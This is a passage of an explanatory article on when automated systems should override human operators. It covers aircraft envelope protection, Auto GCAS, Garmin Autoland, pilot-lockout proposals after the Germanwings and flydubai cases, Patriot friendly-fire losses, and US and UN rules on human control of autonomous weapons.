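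Telling crews in advance which switch to use also matters a great deal. The same air-data fault struck another Qantas A330 on 27 December 2008. By then the airline's pilots had a new procedure, and the crew removed the risk within 28 seconds by shutting down the air-data part of the faulty unit, without having to diagnose anything first. The October crew had left that part on until landing. The December flight had no pitch-down, though it might not have had one anyway, since in 2006 a crew had flown with the fault for half an hour without any effect on the controls.

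The switches that worked were not obvious. A pilot who wants the nose to come up pulls, and may not realize that the answer is to turn off a working computer that is acting on bad data from another component. After the Nagoya crash, Airbus changed its design so that a firm push disconnects the autopilot, and after the MAX crashes, Boeing changed its design so that a firm pull can always counter MCAS. Building the response around the pilot's natural movement seems better than relying on memory, though it can't help with a fault like the one on Qantas 72, which was over before the pilot's pull took effect.

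### British Airways 919: when the protections drop out

Switching off an air-data unit saved the Lufthansa crew because it put the aircraft into alternate law. An aircraft can also enter alternate law without the crew wanting it to, at a much worse moment.

On 6 July 2026 a British Airways A320 from Düsseldorf was approaching London Heathrow when part of its air-data system failed. IBTimes UK's *British Airways Jet Issues Emergency Mayday Over London After Mid-Air Stall Warnings*, which draws on a notice from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), reports that the flight controls went into alternate law and a stall warning sounded. The crew abandoned the approach, declared an urgency and circled while they worked through their checklists. On the second approach, the warning sounded again at about 3,000 feet. The crew made what the AAIB called a "potentially abrupt recovery manoeuvre",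 descended to about 2,200 feet, declared a mayday and landed safely, with nobody hurt.

The AAIB has classed the event as a loss of control in flight, and its investigation is still open. It has not confirmed tabloid claims that the aircraft stalled or that the first officer blundered. A German account, *AAIB untersucht Mayday-Notfall bei British Airways* (2026), quotes the agency as attributing a stall warning to the air-data failure, so it is unclear whether the wing was ever close to a stall.

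The crew had no easy way to find out. In alternate law nothing stops the aircraft from stalling, so pilots have to take the stall warning seriously, but the warning depends on the same sort of data that has just failed. On the A330, as the ATSB explained, the alternate-law warning sounds when the highest valid angle-of-attack reading passes the threshold, so one bad reading can set it off if the system still counts it as valid. The Qantas crew heard false stall warnings for most of an hour and sensibly flew on, because the other instruments showed normal flight and they were at 37,000 feet. At 3,000 feet, a crew may have no room to recover if it ignores a real warning, and responding to a false one would lose height it can't easily spare.

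## When does an aircraft take control from its pilot altogether?

The crew of British Airways 919, like every other crew in those incidents, was awake and trying to land safely. Envelope protection relies on having such a crew. It can stop an Airbus from stalling, but an A320 can descend into a mountain at normal speed, with its wings level, without coming near any of the system's limits. If the pilot has passed out or wants to crash, something else has to control where the aircraft goes.

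Some fighter jets can take control for the few seconds needed to avoid hitting the ground, and some small aircraft can land themselves when the pilot seems to be unconscious. No airliner can lock out a pilot who is awake and hostile, though Boeing patented a way to do it in 2006.

### How a fighter pulls itself away from the ground

Fighter pilots can black out in a hard turn. In May 2016, a trainee with the call sign Ocho was following his instructor through one over the American Southwest, each in his own F-16. He recalled in Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that his vision normally narrowed gradually as the g-forces increased, but that day he blacked out without warning. The next thing he heard was his instructor saying "recover" over the radio several times. When he opened his eyes, he was descending fast toward the ground, and his aircraft had already started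 to roll upright on its own.

The aircraft had the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Lockheed Martin developed with NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). According to AFRL, the system uses satellite positioning and a stored map of the terrain. The computer works out a profile of the ground around the aircraft's path and keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now. As soon as this recovery path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear.

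How late can it wait? Take an F-16 in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second, about 390 knots. The formula for height lost in a pull-up, which gave the airliner figures earlier, gives

h = (200²/9.81) · ln[(5 − cos 30°)/(5 − 1)] ≈ 135 m

If the aircraft isn't upright, it has to roll first. It is descending at 200 × sin 30°, or 100 metres per second, so it loses another 100 m during one second of rolling. The recovery therefore has to start at about 235 m, when the aircraft is 2.3 seconds from hitting the ground.

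| Dive angle | Height lost in the 5 g pull | Height lost in one second of rolling | Height at which recovery must start | Time left before impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 15 m | 35 m | 50 m | 1.4 s |
| 30 degrees | 135 m | 100 m | 235 m | 2.3 s |
| 60 degrees | 480 m | 175 m | 655 m | 3.8 s |

These figures are for flat ground, constant speed and a full 5 g from the start, so a real system needs some margin. But they show why a fixed minimum height would work badly. A minimum high enough to save a pilot in a 60-degree dive would interrupt nearly everything a fighter does near the ground.

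A warning isn't a good substitute for an automatic pull-up. If a conscious pilot needs two seconds to react, the warning in the 30-degree dive has to sound at 435 m. Pilots at that height are often diving on purpose and about to pull up, so many of the warnings would be false. By 235 m, where Auto GCAS acts, a pilot who meant to pull up would almost always have done so. In Dekker and Woods's terms, a fighter pointing at the ground is an anomaly, and Auto GCAS waits until that anomaly has very probably become an exception. It doesn't need to detect whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or staring at a target.

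The developers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to avoid collisions. A system that commands violent manoeuvres near the ground could kill people if its data were wrong, as MCAS did, so it is better for it to fail to prevent a rare collision than to cause one. Pilots who found the system a nuisance would also want to turn it off, and it could not save them if they did. Ocho's instructor, Luke O'Sullivan, told Thuloweit he had not thought much about the work that went into keeping the system from interfering with what pilots were trying to do.

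According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, pilots can override the system. They do this with a switch, so an unconscious pilot cannot. The override matters if the terrain map is wrong or the pilot can see a way out that the computer has not evaluated.

The same undated page credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, the highest count published by any of its developers. AFRL had counted 11 pilots by July 2020, and later 12. The true number may be higher, since the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reported in May that the system was still being expanded on the F-16 but gave no new total. Counting a save also requires judging what would have happened without the system. Ocho woke up and pulled back on the stick himself, adding to a recovery the system had already begun. He might conceivably have recovered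 alone, but he had so few seconds left that it would be strange to leave him out of the count.

Before Auto GCAS, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths came from flying a working aircraft into the ground, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). AFRL, a developer of the system, estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98% of these accidents. Even a much lower figure would make it one of the better safety devices in military aviation. The Air Force began fitting the system to the F-35 in 2019, and Weber reports that more than 3,200 F-35s will eventually have it.

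A similar system for preventing mid-air collisions has been harder to introduce. It also takes control only at the last instant, so that pilots can still practise dogfighting at close range. But because other fighters move, unlike mapped terrain, the aircraft have to exchange positions continuously. AFRL described the software as ready ahead of flight tests planned for 2022, but said that no suitable encrypted data link existed to carry this information.

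Airliners couldn't simply copy the fighter version. At 2.5 g, the most an A320's computers allow, the pull-up in the 30-degree example takes about 350 m of height instead of 135. An automatic system would therefore have to act much earlier, when it is harder to tell whether the crew is already dealing with the problem. The pull-up could also injure people walking around the cabin, since a much smaller manoeuvre caused the injuries on Qantas 72.

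### How a small aircraft lands without its pilot

Pulling up is enough for a fighter pilot who will wake in a few seconds, but it wouldn't have helped the six people who died on a Learjet in October 1999, including the golfer Payne Stewart. The cabin lost pressure, the crew passed out, and the aircraft flew on for nearly four hours before it spun into the ground in South Dakota. The accident directly inspired Emergency Autoland, according to The Air Current, an aviation trade publication. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, designed Autoland to fly an aircraft to an airport and land it if the pilot is incapacitated.

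Garmin has two systems that can act in turn. Emergency Descent Mode starts when the cabin pressure falls abnormally low, and it takes the aircraft down towards air that people can breathe. Autoland starts in one of three ways:

- Somebody on board presses a button.
- The pilot doesn't touch anything for a certain period.
- Emergency Descent Mode has been running for a sustained time.

Autoland then engages the autopilot and autothrottle. It holds the wings level, or climbs if terrain is nearby, while it chooses an airport by runway size, wind, rain and other factors. On the way, it transmits spoken messages on the emergency frequency and the airport's frequency. It lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

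Both systems fly the aircraft through the autopilot, so a pilot can cancel either one by disconnecting it. Garmin worried more about someone cancelling Autoland by mistake. Phil Straub, an executive vice president at Garmin, told The Air Current that the company did not want frantic passengers "trying to do things they shouldn't do". So Garmin gave passengers a touchscreen for talking to air traffic control, which keeps their hands away from the flight controls and the disconnect button.

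Two of the three triggers rely on a guess about whether the pilot is conscious. Low cabin pressure is good evidence that people may be losing consciousness, and a long period without any input at the controls is some evidence that they already have. Neither is proof, but it was reasonable to let the system start by itself because a healthy pilot can cancel a mistaken activation with one press, while failing to activate when the pilot is unconscious kills everyone aboard.

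Autoland's role as a last resort also affected how reliable it had to be. Airliners have landed themselves in fog for decades, using double or triple sets of equipment at airports with suitable radio guidance. The target for airliners is no more than one catastrophe in a billion flight hours. Straub said that meeting it would have put Autoland out of reach for most small aircraft, and the FAA and its European counterpart generally agreed to relax some requirements for a system that would only fly when nobody else could. Garmin declined to say which ones.

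Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland fails on one landing in 100. If the only pilot is unconscious and nobody else can fly, Autoland turns near-certain death into a 99% chance of survival. But if two healthy pilots would crash once in 10,000 such landings, leaving Autoland on makes their landing a hundred times more dangerous. The case for certifying the system was therefore strong only if the pilots really were incapacitated.

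### The first real landing, with two conscious pilots

On 20 December 2025, a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. It was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Emergency Descent Mode and then Autoland engaged automatically, and Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

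AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* quotes the messages that followed, in which a synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" and an emergency landing in 19 minutes on runway 30 right. The tower controller thought the aircraft had no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway in case somebody could hear, and held other traffic. The King Air landed safely. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that Garmin later confirmed this was the first time Autoland had handled a real emergency from start to finish.

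Both pilots had been conscious throughout. Their employer, Buffalo River Aviation, said that they had deliberately left the system on while they monitored it, ready to take over. They were in cloud and ice above mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. The company also blamed the system's "binary (all-or-nothing)" design, because the crew could not take back the radio and keep the automatic flying. Another pilot in the area recorded one of the crew saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency.

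The broadcast was wrong because Autoland can't detect whether a pilot is conscious, so it can't distinguish a crew that chooses not to cancel the landing from one that is unable to. A button that let the pilots confirm they were awake without ending the landing would probably have solved this and given the controller much better information. Straub acknowledged that Garmin was learning from the event. Its designers had spent less time on what a conscious pilot might want.

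The flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies that result from incapacitation, but a pilot in command may break any rule as far as an emergency requires. The pilots had a very good reason to leave Autoland on, because oxygen masks sometimes fail. If they had cancelled it and then passed out, they would have been relying on it to start again. However, the manual contained little guidance on supervising the system. For example, it left out that Autoland can't abort a landing and go around. If a vehicle had strayed onto the runway, the pilots would have had a few seconds to notice, disconnect Autoland and climb away by hand.

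A reader who replied to Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, on the aviation site AVweb, thought the pilots should have taken over from Autoland. He said the system held the unpressurised aircraft at 18,000 feet for ten minutes while it crossed the mountains, when lower ground lay to the west. He suspected that fear, or too much reliance on the system, had kept a capable crew from acting. Nobody has confirmed his reading of the flight. If he is right about the route, it is a more serious problem for the unconscious pilots Autoland was built to help, because they might not be breathing oxygen as this crew was.

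The FAA opened an investigation. The Air Current noted that the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame for a crash, whether or not they had the information they needed to supervise the system. That seems right, and a bit unfair. They had the authority to cancel it throughout, but they had to judge when to do so without knowing the system's failure rate or limits.

### Germanwings 9525

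On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf stepped out of the cockpit. The co-pilot locked him out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilot had a mental illness his employer didn't know about, according to Hindustan Times' *Flydubai cockpit attack*.

He set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The descent lasted about ten minutes and stayed well within the A320's hard limits.

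After the hijackings of September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that resist force and small-arms fire, to keep attackers out. On many airliners, cabin crew can request entry on a keypad, and the door unlocks after a short delay if nobody inside responds, so that they can reach a pilot who has collapsed. But a pilot inside can press a switch to refuse. The design lets whoever is in the cockpit make the final decision because it assumes that the threat is outside.

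Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that two authorised people stay in the cockpit at all times, usually by having a cabin crew member step in when a pilot leaves. EASA relaxed this advice in 2016 and returned to it in May 2026, but the advice is still not binding.

### Flydubai 1073

Four months later, a co-pilot attacked a captain while both were at their posts. Much of the public information about the attack comes from officials and the press, and the investigation was still open in October 2026, so some details are much better established than others.

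A flydubai Boeing 737 MAX 8 left Dubai for Tel Aviv on 30 September 2026 with 174 people on board. About two and a half hours into the flight, it fell nearly 14,000 feet in less than 30 seconds, according to tracking data and Israeli officials, and lost most of its rudder. Passengers and crew got into the cockpit and restrained the co-pilot. The Indian Express' *Flydubai attack* (2026) describes how two other flydubai pilots, travelling as extra crew for the return trip, took the controls and landed at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia. The captain, Smit Machchhar, survived with serious head injuries.

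Thanh Niên's *Cơ trưởng chuyến bay Flydubai kể lại 'điều đáng sợ nhất'* relays Machchhar's own account from an interview with The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates. At first he thought part of the aircraft had broken and hit him on the head. He tried to block the blows, reached for the door control and shouted for a colleague. Then he heard the engines wind down and felt the nose drop.

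A spokesperson for Israel's prime minister also said that the captain released the door, but a passenger who helped force entry told reporters that it apparently wasn't locked. Investigators have not published a finding about the engines either. Ynet's *flydubai attacker may have shut down engines during 16,000-foot plunge, report says* (2026) reports an Italian newspaper's claim that the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot and may have shut the engines down. The claim fits what the captain heard, but part of it relies on how other Boeing captains interpreted the emergency lighting in a passenger's video.

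The account of the co-pilot's motive comes from prosecutors. In their first statement, reported in Al-Monitor's *UAE investigators say flydubai co-pilot was planning 'terrorist act'* (2026), they said that he had used the cockpit's emergency axe but gave no reason. On 9 October, Pavithran's *flydubai incident probe* (2026) reported their fuller allegations. They said that he meant to crash into the passenger terminal at Ben Gurion Airport, had flown the route twice to prepare, and had confessed in his lawyer's presence. They were still looking for possible accomplices.

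They also said his recruitment checks had shown no warning signs. Știrile ProTV's *Cine este copilotul acuzat că a încercat să comită un atac terorist* relays reports by Al Arabiya and CNN, citing unnamed sources, that Oman had already barred him from flying because of extremist views. If so, the warning didn't reach his new employer, a problem airlines and governments could fix without changing the aircraft.

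### The case for locking a pilot out

A two-person rule would not have changed who was in the flydubai cockpit, since both pilots were there. The flight survived because a badly wounded man managed to call for help, the passengers were willing to fight, and two spare pilots happened to be on board. It would be unwise to count on all of that again. Mint's *In a world of drones and self-driving cars, can technology secure flights* argues that safety may need more help from technology, and notes that Autoland, now in over 2,000 aircraft, already takes full control when a pilot can't fly.

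Boeing's "uninterruptible" autopilot would have gone further. FlightGlobal reported at the time of the patent that pilots, onboard sensors or a government agency using a radio or satellite link could switch it on during a hijacking. The aircraft would then fly to a predetermined landing place, and nobody on board could take back control. According to the patent's wording, quoted in Mandour Law's *Patented Boeing Autopilot Technology Questioned in Missing Malaysia Flight MH370*, the system could disconnect the onboard controls, draw its power by a route that the cockpit switches didn't control, or both.

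Auto GCAS and Autoland are acceptable even though they can act on incomplete evidence, because a pilot who disagrees can cancel them. A lockout has to work against a hostile pilot who is awake, trained and determined to beat it, so it can't have an override in the cockpit. If it starts by mistake, a healthy crew can't correct it.

### Hacking, false alarms and intent

A link that lets someone on the ground take control of an aircraft from its pilots might also let an unauthorized person do so. When European researchers were working on a similar idea, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected in a short post, *Remote-Control Airplane Software*, that it would make it possible to hijack an aircraft without boarding it. Airliners never received such systems because of fear of hacking, according to *WSJ* (2026), the Russian state agency ПРАЙМ's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

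There is some evidence that the fear is realistic. In *Remote Hack of a Boeing 757*, Schneier quotes a US Homeland Security official who said that his team had got into a 757's systems by radio in 2016, two days after receiving the aircraft. The details are classified, and getting into an aircraft's systems isn't the same as controlling its flight. But a lockout would build in the connection that an intruder would otherwise have to find. A system with no outside link would avoid most of this danger, but its own software would have to determine when to start.

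Hostile pilots are so rare that even a very good detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one flight in 50 million has a hostile pilot, and the sensors catch every case but also raise a false alarm on one flight in a million. Then 50 of every 51 lockouts would involve innocent crews. If flights last two hours on average, that is about 500 false lockouts in a billion flight hours. The target of no more than one catastrophe per billion hours would allow at most one of those 500 to end in a crash, and the locked-out crew could do nothing to prevent it. Nobody knows the real false-alarm rate, but the frozen and spiking sensors described in the last section suggest that it would not be zero.

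It is hard to see what a better detector would measure. A steep, sudden descent is the correct response to a loss of cabin pressure, and Emergency Descent Mode starts one automatically. A silent radio may have failed, and a locked cockpit door is normal. An emergency differs from an attack in what the pilot intends, and the Indian Express opinion article *Smit Machchhar's heroism forces a rethink of cockpit safety* points out that even the psychological tests airlines use on the ground screen mainly for instability rather than ideology or malice.

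A version of Auto GCAS with no override switch would not avoid the question, even though it would act only on the aircraft's path. It might well have interrupted the Germanwings descent, but it would have to allow landings, and the terminal at Ben Gurion, the alleged target of the flydubai co-pilot, is beside runways. It would also have to allow landings away from runways. In 2009 a US Airways crew landed an A320 on the Hudson River after birds stopped both engines, and everyone survived.

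The engines are also a difficulty. A NASA-hosted presentation on systems to assist a pilot from the ground warned that stopping a rogue pilot might require intercepting every system that could endanger the flight, not just the autopilot and flight controls. It called the possible designs expensive and highly disruptive to existing aircraft. If the flydubai co-pilot did shut down the engines, a lockout that covered only the flight controls would have left the aircraft without engine power.

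A plausible compromise is a button that either pilot could press to commit the aircraft to an automatic landing that nobody on board could cancel. It would need no radio link or test of intent, because the pilot under attack would decide when to use it. A hostile pilot who pressed it would only send the aircraft to an airport. Machchhar, who had time to reach for the door control, might have had time to press it. The Germanwings captain, who was outside the cockpit, would have needed another button in the cabin. If someone pressed it by mistake, the crew could not take back control if a fire broke out or the runway were blocked. The button would also be useless if the attacker could still reach the engine switches.

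A remote system would also need someone on the ground to operate it. According to the Indian Express article, no regulator has been willing to decide who would control it. An international flight may involve one country's airline, another's airspace and a third's passengers, and those countries may not all want the same government to be able to fly the plane.

Boeing seems to be considering a milder approach for its next generation of aircraft. According to ПРАЙМ's summary, pilots would keep the final decision on how the aircraft flies, but new automatic safeguards could make it harder to cause a crash, by accident or on purpose. Boeing declined to comment on preventing deliberate crashes.

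Such safeguards might gain time, although a determined pilot could presumably defeat them. An aircraft descending at 15 degrees, about as steeply as an A330's pitch limit allows, loses roughly 5,900 feet in 30 seconds at 450 knots. The flydubai aircraft lost more than twice that. The extra height could have been valuable on that flight, because help was just outside the cockpit and the door opened. On the Germanwings flight, the captain had most of ten minutes but couldn't get into the cockpit.

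## How do armed forces keep control of automated weapons and uncrewed aircraft?

Air-defence crews can have as little time to correct a machine as a pilot whose aircraft suddenly pitches down, and a mistake can kill people on their own side. Soldiers usually say there is a "human in the loop" when a weapon acts by consent, firing only if the operator approves, and a "human on the loop" when it acts by exception, firing unless the operator stops it. If the operator runs out of time, a weapon acting by consent does not fire and an incoming missile gets through, while one acting by exception fires even if its target is a friendly aircraft.

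### How long does an operator have?

Suppose a radar first detects a missile 30 km away, flying straight at the battery at 1,000 metres per second. The missile will arrive in 30 seconds. If the crew wants to hit it at least 5 km away, the interceptor has to reach it within 25 seconds. The interceptor needs 5 seconds to fly 5 km at an average of 1,000 metres per second. If the computer takes 6 seconds to track and classify the target, and the launcher takes 2 seconds to fire, the operator has 12 seconds to look at the screen, decide and respond.

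More generally, the time left for the operator is

t = (R − d)/v − d/u − m

where R is the distance at which the radar first detects the missile, d is the distance at which the interceptor must hit it, v and u are the speeds of the missile and the interceptor, and m is the time the machine needs for everything else.

| First detected at | Missile speed | Time until arrival | Time left for the operator |
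|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 300 m/s | 100 s | 70 s |
| 30 km | 1,000 m/s | 30 s | 12 s |
| 20 km | 1,000 m/s | 20 s | 2 s |
| 30 km | 2,000 m/s | 15 s | None |

Asking for consent makes little difference against the slowest missile, but against the fastest it would leave the battery defenceless. It also limits how many missiles the battery can engage. An operator who needs 3 seconds per target can approve four engagements in 12 seconds, so six missiles from a salvo of ten would get through. Under exception, the battery could fire at all ten, but the operator would have the same 12 seconds to notice if one of the targets was actually a friendly aircraft.

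Commanders can partly avoid this problem by deciding earlier. For example, they can allow automatic fire only within a set area and period, while their own aircraft stay away. This works only if everyone's aircraft are where the commander expects them to be.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator intervenes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

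The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Both crew members died. According to the board of inquiry findings that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world rather than the ones Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado met them as it began to descend.

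The crew saw a symbol for an unidentified target coming straight at them. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through another battery and had little information about the surrounding air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

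The crew had five times as long as the operator in the 12-second example, and the launch needed their approval. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had little information that contradicted it. The board thought that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Asking the same crew to approve the launch a second time, with the same information, would hardly have helped.

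The next day an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, a Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down near Karbala, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described the second loss in his 2018 book *Army of None*. After the Tornado loss, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When a false missile track appeared, the battery received an order to ready its launchers. It was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. If this account is right, the crew authorised the launch without realising it.

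The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in January 2005. It counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. One that mistook one flight in 5,000 for a missile would produce about eight false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

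The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. The Army added satellite radios to connect Patriot battalions with headquarters that had a wider view of the airspace, and changed the software that identifies and classifies targets. Both changes gave crews better information, which the crew that shot down the Tornado had most obviously lacked.

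### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets an operator has selected. The operator can select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. A missile that finds its target after launch can still be semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it very likely to find only the chosen target.

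Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve every shot. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the original 2012 directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association noted that the 2012 version left "appropriate levels" undefined, and the 2023 glossary doesn't define the phrase either. Because the wording is vague, the Pentagon can treat a battery under missile attack differently from a drone searching for vehicles, but it is also hard to show that a weapon breaks the rule.

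Under the directive, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Its controls must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. If Scharre's account is correct, a display that did this might have saved the F/A-18. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Pentagon's principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, require a way to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour.

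Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces can field it. Defences that an operator supervises, and can stop before they cause unacceptable damage, can skip this review if they fire only at objects, not people, and protect crewed bases, crewed vehicles or deployed uncrewed vehicles from very fast or numerous attacks. A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would probably qualify. The exemption makes sense because such a crew has so little time, but it also means that a weapon much like the one that shot down the Tornado could avoid the strictest review.

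The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for limits on these waivers and more openness about the reviews. It also pointed out that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones.

All the weapons covered by the directive still need realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and check that later software changes haven't weakened critical safety features. The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still completing the mission, and the Pentagon explicitly rejects minimising the risk by never firing.

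Outsiders can't easily tell how well projects follow such rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about a separate set of guidelines for responsible AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so these answers aren't evidence that the Pentagon has fielded an uncontrolled weapon. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

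### Has the directive changed since 2023?

President Trump ordered an update in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue it and required yearly reviews afterwards. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. By early December the press had not reported that the Pentagon had issued the update, so the 2023 version may well still have been in force.

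The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which could fit either consent or exception. It also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a military AI system without federal knowledge and approval. This would stop a supplier from switching off a weapon during a battle, but a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would also need the government's approval to act on it.

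Outside the government, the law and policy site Just Security argued for tighter definitions rather than a complete rewrite. *Defining Autonomy* went further and proposed counting the software that combines sensor data and picks targets as a weapon system in its own right. An operator who approves a target the software has picked depends heavily on that software, even if the weapon itself has no autonomy.

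The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The new doctrine foresees a move from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and warns that the speed of war may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine looks ahead. The 2023 directive wouldn't prevent this move to AI-initiated action.

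Congress might set firmer limits. On 10 June, a Senate committee approved a bill that emphasises human judgment and responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The committee's approval did not make the bill law.

### What the UN talks propose

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. A formal group of government experts has led the work since 2017. Under the group's draft text, states would ban autonomous weapons that can't be used without breaking the laws of war, such as those that can't be aimed at a specific military target. For other autonomous weapons, they would require human judgment and control suited to the context, with limits on a weapon's targets, the area it covers and how long it operates.

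Those limits would let a person exercise control before the weapon starts, as when a commander allows automatic fire in a defined area. A treaty requiring a person to approve every shot would rule out many existing missile defences, so the states that rely on them would be unlikely to sign it.

The countries involved describe human control differently. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, contrasts the American phrase with Britain's "meaningful human control" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Britain seeks meaningful control through human involvement suited to the context. The British phrase sounds stricter, but how strict it is depends on what counts as meaningful.

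In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group that its draft was a good enough basis to begin negotiating an agreement. The UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The group was due to report to a conference of the treaty's members that November. But the talks work by consensus, so one state can block an agreement.

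### How people command an uncrewed fighter

Someone flying a drone by remote control commands each turn. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed fighters, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, that need much less attention. A person gives the aircraft a task, such as patrolling an area, and limits, such as a minimum height or a border it must not cross. Mission software then chooses the manoeuvres, and an autopilot turns them into movements of the control surfaces.

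Air Force officials have said that a person will still decide when these aircraft use their weapons. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the same aircraft could therefore be near level 10 when it turns and at level 5 when it fires. Human control of the weapons depends on a working radio link. If an enemy jams the link, the aircraft can still fly home by itself, but no one can authorize it to fire.

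The best-known demonstration of software choosing an aircraft's manoeuvres used the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, flew it under AI control on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Some of these flights included mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights.

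The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed they would cover the distance in just over a second, so somebody on the ground would have had no time to veto a bad turn. The safety pilots were better placed because they could feel the aircraft move and didn't depend on a radio link. The tests are good evidence that AI can fly a dogfight under close supervision, but don't show how safe the aircraft would be with nobody on board.

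Faults outside the mission software can also cause an uncrewed fighter to crash. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, one of the Air Force's new uncrewed prototypes, crashed shortly after take-off, injuring nobody. Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that the aircraft's maker, General Atomics, traced the crash to the way the autopilot calculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president said the fault came from a newly designed, high-performance autopilot.

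Weight and balance matter because the same movement of a control surface pitches a light aircraft more sharply than a heavy one, and a tail-heavy aircraft more sharply than a nose-heavy one. An autopilot with the wrong figures can therefore give the wrong command even if the person's instructions were sensible and the mission software interpreted them correctly. This aircraft also had no safety pilot to take over and very little height to recover. The explanation is plausible, though it comes from the company that built the autopilot.

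General Atomics changed the software, and the aircraft resumed flying. Stassis (2026) reported on 1 December that a YFQ-42A had fired an air-to-air missile at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert (*YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*).

### Is a veto still control if it is too short to use?

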